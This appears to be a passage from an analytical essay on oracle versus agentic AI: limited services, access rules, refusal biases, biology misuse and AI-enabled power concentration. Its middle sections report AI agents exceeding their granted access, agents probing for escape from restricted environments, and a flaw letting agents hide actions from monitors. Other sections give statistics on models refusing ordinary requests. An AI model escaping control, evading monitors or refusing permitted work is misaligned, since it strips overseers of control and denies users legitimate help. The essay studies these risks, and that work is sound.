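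Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to study, which sources to look up and how long to work on a problem can learn more from the same resources. He also argues that an agent can always behave as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This holds for performance, provided that the agent learns when acting doesn't help. It doesn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent that could limit itself to answering may not do so. Prediction from fixed data may also remain the most efficient way to acquire most of a system's knowledge. In that case, developers would gain most from a large predictor with a small amount of agency added, which would favor designs like LawZero's.

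Competition makes it harder for any one developer to hold back. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a company that put safety first would refuse to release a dangerous model, fall behind in the race and become irrelevant. Governments face a similar problem with rival countries. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories make their systems agentic simply because users want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to make systems behave more like agents. If so, a model may keep some of the habits it learned while using tools even after the tools are removed.

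The pressure is visible in how companies use AI, though more clearly in large organisations than in smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among organisations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

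Question-answering systems are still more common. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. The financial case for agents is also less clear than Branwen's argument suggests. Large companies are adding agents faster than they are reporting profits from AI, and the share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. The profit figures are respondents' own estimates and cover all kinds of AI, so they can't show whether agents pay for themselves.

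Automation can also make a model's work worse. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in its chat app and through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. In one week of February 2026, 58% of API conversations were "directive", meaning that the user handed over a task and took whatever came back, compared with 33% in the chat app. For 258 kinds of task that appeared in both, the success rate was about 16 percentage points higher in the app, although the API saved more time. A model judged which conversations had succeeded, and companies may send harder versions of a task through the API, so the lack of human involvement may explain only part of the gap.

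### Services with limits

Deployers could use many small services, each with a fixed job, instead of choosing between a system that only answers and one that may do anything. This is the idea behind Eric Drexler's AI services model. The letting agency might have one service that sorts tenants' emails, another that books plumbers at up to £150 a visit, and a third that orders parts, with each stopping when its job is done.

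Removing an ability can be more reliable than using a guardrail to catch every misuse of it. If one of the scaffold's ten options is to close a request without the tenant's agreement, 40,951 of the 100,000 possible five-step plans (41%) include that action at least once. When the programmer removes the option, only the other 59,049 (9⁵) plans remain, so the guardrail no longer has to catch the bad ones. But the scaffold may find a substitute, such as emailing tenants a form with the box agreeing to closure already ticked.

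Bengio and colleagues list narrower knowledge, a smaller range of actions and a shorter planning horizon among the ways to reduce the risks of agents. With ten options at each step, shortening the horizon from five steps to two cuts the number of plans from 100,000 to 100, which the manager could read in under two hours. However, the agency would miss good plans that need a third step.

Limits on separate services may not be enough once somebody combines them. If the manager writes a scaffold that runs all three services to pursue one goal, she has rebuilt the agent. A £150 limit on each visit doesn't stop it from booking a thousand visits, so she would also need limits on the combination, such as a total budget.

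Limited services also don't stop anyone else from building an agent. Drexler accepts this, saying of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated" (quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*). That post argues that tools will probably be components of any AI that reliably follows instructions, and that the methods used to build such an AI would also make it easy to build a misaligned agent. It concludes that this danger applies to every approach to safe AI, so it is hardly a reason to abandon research on tools. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not reduce the commercial pressure.

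### Removing the power to act

A deployer can also withdraw abilities that a system already has. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly exceeded the access their developers had given them. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated digest of a news report, the company then stopped all training, evaluation and tool-connected use of its top models from 20 September.

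The restriction on tools is the most relevant part for oracles. It left the models unchanged and, as worded, would have let OpenAI's staff keep asking them questions, provided the models could only reply. A company can therefore turn a system that acts into one that only answers by changing how it is deployed, which takes much less time than training a new one.

It can move the system back just as easily. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had replaced the general ban with a narrower rule that the most advanced models train without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company is still searching its research systems for ways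 a model could escape.

OpenAI had used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is a weaker assurance than finding no route at all, and it comes from the company that was testing its own systems.

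The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Disconnecting a model's tools makes it an oracle only if the disconnection works, and outsiders could not yet confirm that OpenAI's new limits worked.

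Also, OpenAI could disconnect only the tools it controlled. A customer who receives only text can still write a loop like the letting agency's and connect the answers to her own mailbox, bank account or machinery.

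## Who may ask, and for what

A deployer can control who gets an oracle's answers and on which subjects, but not what customers do with them. A grid engineer deciding where to keep a spare transformer might ask which electrical substation would cause the longest blackout in the region if it failed. A saboteur might ask the same question in the same words. An honest oracle without aims would give both of them the same correct answer.

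### Honest answers for harmful people

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats this neutrality as an advantage, since "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant" to people designing a safe oracle. But neutrality also means that someone with terrible aims could use an oracle built for good ones. The paper acknowledges that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, and LawZero says that its safety case does not cover deliberate misuse. An oracle's honesty makes misuse more dangerous, because reliable answers help a saboteur more than unreliable ones.

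To help the engineer and not the saboteur, somebody has to weigh what each would do with the answer. Suppose that a correct answer is worth £1,000 on average when an engineer gets it and does £10 million of damage when a saboteur does. If m is the share of askers who are saboteurs, b the benefit and h the harm, answering does more good than harm only if

(1 − m)b > mh, or m < b / (b + h).

Here the limit is about one saboteur in 10,000 askers. It depends only on the consequences of answering, not on whether the answer is true. With a list of banned words, nobody has to make this calculation when a question arrives, but whoever wrote the list has already roughly judged what people would do with the answers.

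### Whether refusing brings aims back

A system that withholds an answer to prevent a blackout is optimising for an outcome, if only to a small degree. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges this and calls the predictor and its guardrail together "intentionally consequence-sensitive", though the predictor alone is not. The aim is in the guardrail, where people can inspect it, and the predictor never acquires it through training.

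How much such a filter can steer people depends on how many options it has. If it can only release an answer unchanged or withhold it, it can frustrate the saboteur, and sometimes the engineer, but it can't mislead either of them. Refusals are safer when the user can recognize them. If the filter could instead choose the least harmful of fifty rewritten answers, it might pick one that names an unimportant substation, and the engineer would keep her spare transformer in the wrong place without knowing it.

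Even a visible refusal can reveal information. If the region has 40 substations, the saboteur could ask about each one in turn. If the filter answers "no" 39 times and refuses once, he learns which one matters. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse all 40 questions, including the harmless ones.

The filter also has to stay fixed. If the deployer's software automatically adjusts it to reduce the number of reported incidents, the adjustment process is a small optimiser, and it might meet its target by refusing the customers who report incidents. Even a fixed filter adds a consistency that the oracle lacks, because it applies one definition of harm to every conversation. A mistake in that definition therefore biases the results in the same direction every time.

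Developers of today's chat assistants usually train the model itself to refuse, which makes it harder to tell a refusal from a poor answer. The weaker work that Zhou and Ackerman's models produced for harmful causes may be an example.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested whether trained refusals favour particular outcomes. They sent 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, 576 requests for help with shifting power. No request specified a method, so the method couldn't be the reason for a refusal. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. For requests to take power, refusals rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society.

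Many of these requests were ordinary, such as seeking a promotion that would displace a superior, so a perfect model wouldn't refuse them all. But the pattern shows that the models' refusals depend on who would lose power.

The researchers then swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. Models were slightly more likely to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse. Both American and Chinese models had this bias, so it is unlikely that anyone designed it. When the researchers compared the American and Chinese sides, including their allies, the refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. No individual user would notice this difference, but over a million requests from each side it could mean 17,000 more refusals for one side.

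The models answered with reasoning switched off, so they might behave differently when they reason first. An outside filter built from a language model could have a similar bias, but auditors could run the same swap on the filter alone and correct it without retraining the oracle.

### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

If anyone may ask, a few people will want help with something terrible. Biology is a particular worry because one success could harm so many people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of how much language models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that together modelled work with viruses. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest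 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence.

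The participants' partial progress is more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate.

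The participants had some of the same trouble as the patients in the British medical trial. They struggled to get accurate answers for the harder tasks, and beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. On the one task where the researchers could check this, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Models can answer more questions than their users can put to good use, which makes them less helpful to patients but also offers some protection against misuse. A company that makes its oracle easier for patients to use will probably weaken that protection.

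The trial provides little evidence about models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology models have improved and other software could make general models more useful. An expert might also gain more than a beginner, since she can spot bad advice and ask better questions. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

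Even modest help matters if the harm is large enough. Suppose 100 of an oracle's users want to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding without its help. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 10%. If the oracle makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13%, and at 2.62 times it reaches 23%. These figures are only an illustration, because the trial measured laboratory tasks rather than disasters. They show why an average effect too small to detect in 153 people could still justify a restriction.

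### The best adviser in few hands

Restricting access creates a different problem, because whoever still has the oracle gains an advantage over everyone else. Suppose one political party has a far better oracle than its rivals. The party asks how the opposition will respond to a bill it hasn't yet published, which undecided voters are worth visiting, and which critic would give up his seat for an ambassadorship. All of these questions are legal, and the oracle answers them correctly. The opposition could prepare for much of this if it had the same oracle, but without one it loses slightly more often, both over legislation and in elections.

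*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose two countries are a year apart on a path where the economy doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one. When the leader completes its first doubling, its economy is 9% larger than the follower's. When it completes the fourth, its economy is twice as large, although it is still only a year ahead. With a constant doubling time, the ratio would never change, so the argument depends on AI accelerating growth, which might not happen. The paper adds that a country or company at the frontier could use a temporary advantage to seize new sources of power and make its dominance permanent.

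A lead could also help a small group take over a government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an invented case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and, without oversight, begin using it to gain power. Such a coup might need only a few conspirators instead of the many a traditional one requires. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, partly because people who control an obedient AI could seize power in some of the same ways a misaligned AI could.

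An oracle is less useful to people trying to seize power than a system that can act. The most alarming scenarios involve automated armies and bureaucracies that obey one leader. An AI that can only answer questions can replace the conspirators' strategists and lawyers, and advise them on whom to trust, but they still need soldiers and officials to carry out the plan, and those people can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. This protection lasts only until somebody connects the oracle's answers to machines that do the soldiers' and officials' work.

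*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power isn't in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or rivals fail to correct it. Most work on people using AI to seize power is still theoretical, as Martorell and colleagues note, so its scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is. But conflicts over who controls these systems have already begun. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how such risks will appear.

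### Comparing access rules

The same paper's view that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe applies to any rule a deployer might choose. Several rules help with one danger and make the other worse:

| Rule | Effect on dangerous knowledge | Effect on exclusive advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access with filters | Blocks requests that the filter recognises | Reduces it, because rivals can use the same adviser | Honest users meet refusals, and reworded requests get through |
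| Vetted users only | Keeps out most attackers | Increases it, unless rival groups also qualify | People without the right employer lose access |
| Published question lists or votes | Lets outsiders object before anyone gets an answer | Makes secret use harder | Decisions are slow, and the questions reveal people's plans |
| Several keyholders | Stops one person acting alone | Reduces it if the keyholders have different interests | Urgent questions have to wait |
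| Logging and outside audit | Detects misuse, often afterwards | Reduces it if the owners' questions are logged too | Users lose privacy, and auditors see dangerous answers |

Filters are weak against people who keep rewording a harmful question. If a filter misses 2% of harmful wordings and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Closing the person's account after three attempts cuts this to 6%, but only if they can't open another, so the filter depends on verifying users' identities.

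Vetting can make a risky question safe enough to answer. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about substations is a saboteur, ten times the limit calculated earlier. If vetting admits 95% of engineers and 1% of saboteurs, only about one in 95,000 of those admitted is a saboteur. The check must happen outside the conversation, because anyone can claim to be an engineer. Martorell and colleagues found that models had about twice the odds of refusing to help shift power when the user claimed to be an AI agent, but an agent could avoid the extra refusals by not mentioning that it was one.

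A 2012 proposal for oracles was to publish the questions in advance or put them to a vote. This suits a single powerful oracle that answers a few important questions a year, such as how to reform a tax system. It can't work for a service with millions of users. A vote also offers little protection to a minority if the majority chooses a question that would harm them, and publishing the questions but not the answers leaves the owners with most of their advantage.

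Requiring several people to approve a question guards against one of them being dishonest or easily persuaded. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk volunteers into releasing him. He succeeded in three of five attempts. If each approver gave in to a persuasive colleague 60% of the time, requiring three of them to agree would cut the colleague's chance of success to 22%. This assumes they decide independently, which three managers at the same company might not do.

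The paper recommends testing an oracle's accuracy by checking a random sample of its answers, selected after the oracle has given them. Auditors could select users' questions in the same way. If they review 1% of questions, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one from a harmful project that needs 200, but only a 1% chance if the project needs just one. They might also fail to recognise a harmful question, since the saboteur's question looks just like the engineer's. Reading all of one user's questions together would help, and LawZero's guardrail can also take earlier questions into account.

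Staged access to advanced models is the main current example of vetting. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. The partners run some of the world's most valuable computer infrastructure, and the access is meant to let them strengthen its defences. A forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that Mythos lets smaller groups attack such infrastructure faster and with less expertise, and that a well-timed disruption could help a small group seize power.

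This is a good reason not to release the model to everyone at once, but it makes the choice of partners more important. Several large companies are less likely to conspire than one, though they may share an interest in keeping smaller competitors out. Anthropic says that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, and a stage that long would give the partners a big head start.

Rules for partners and customers don't apply to the developer's own staff, who get a model first and may be able to use it without its filters. To prevent the case described in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, logging would have to begin as soon as the model can answer questions, and someone outside the company would need a copy of the logs or one of the keys. That would slow the company's research, and a company competing with rivals is unlikely to accept the delay unless the rivals have to as well.
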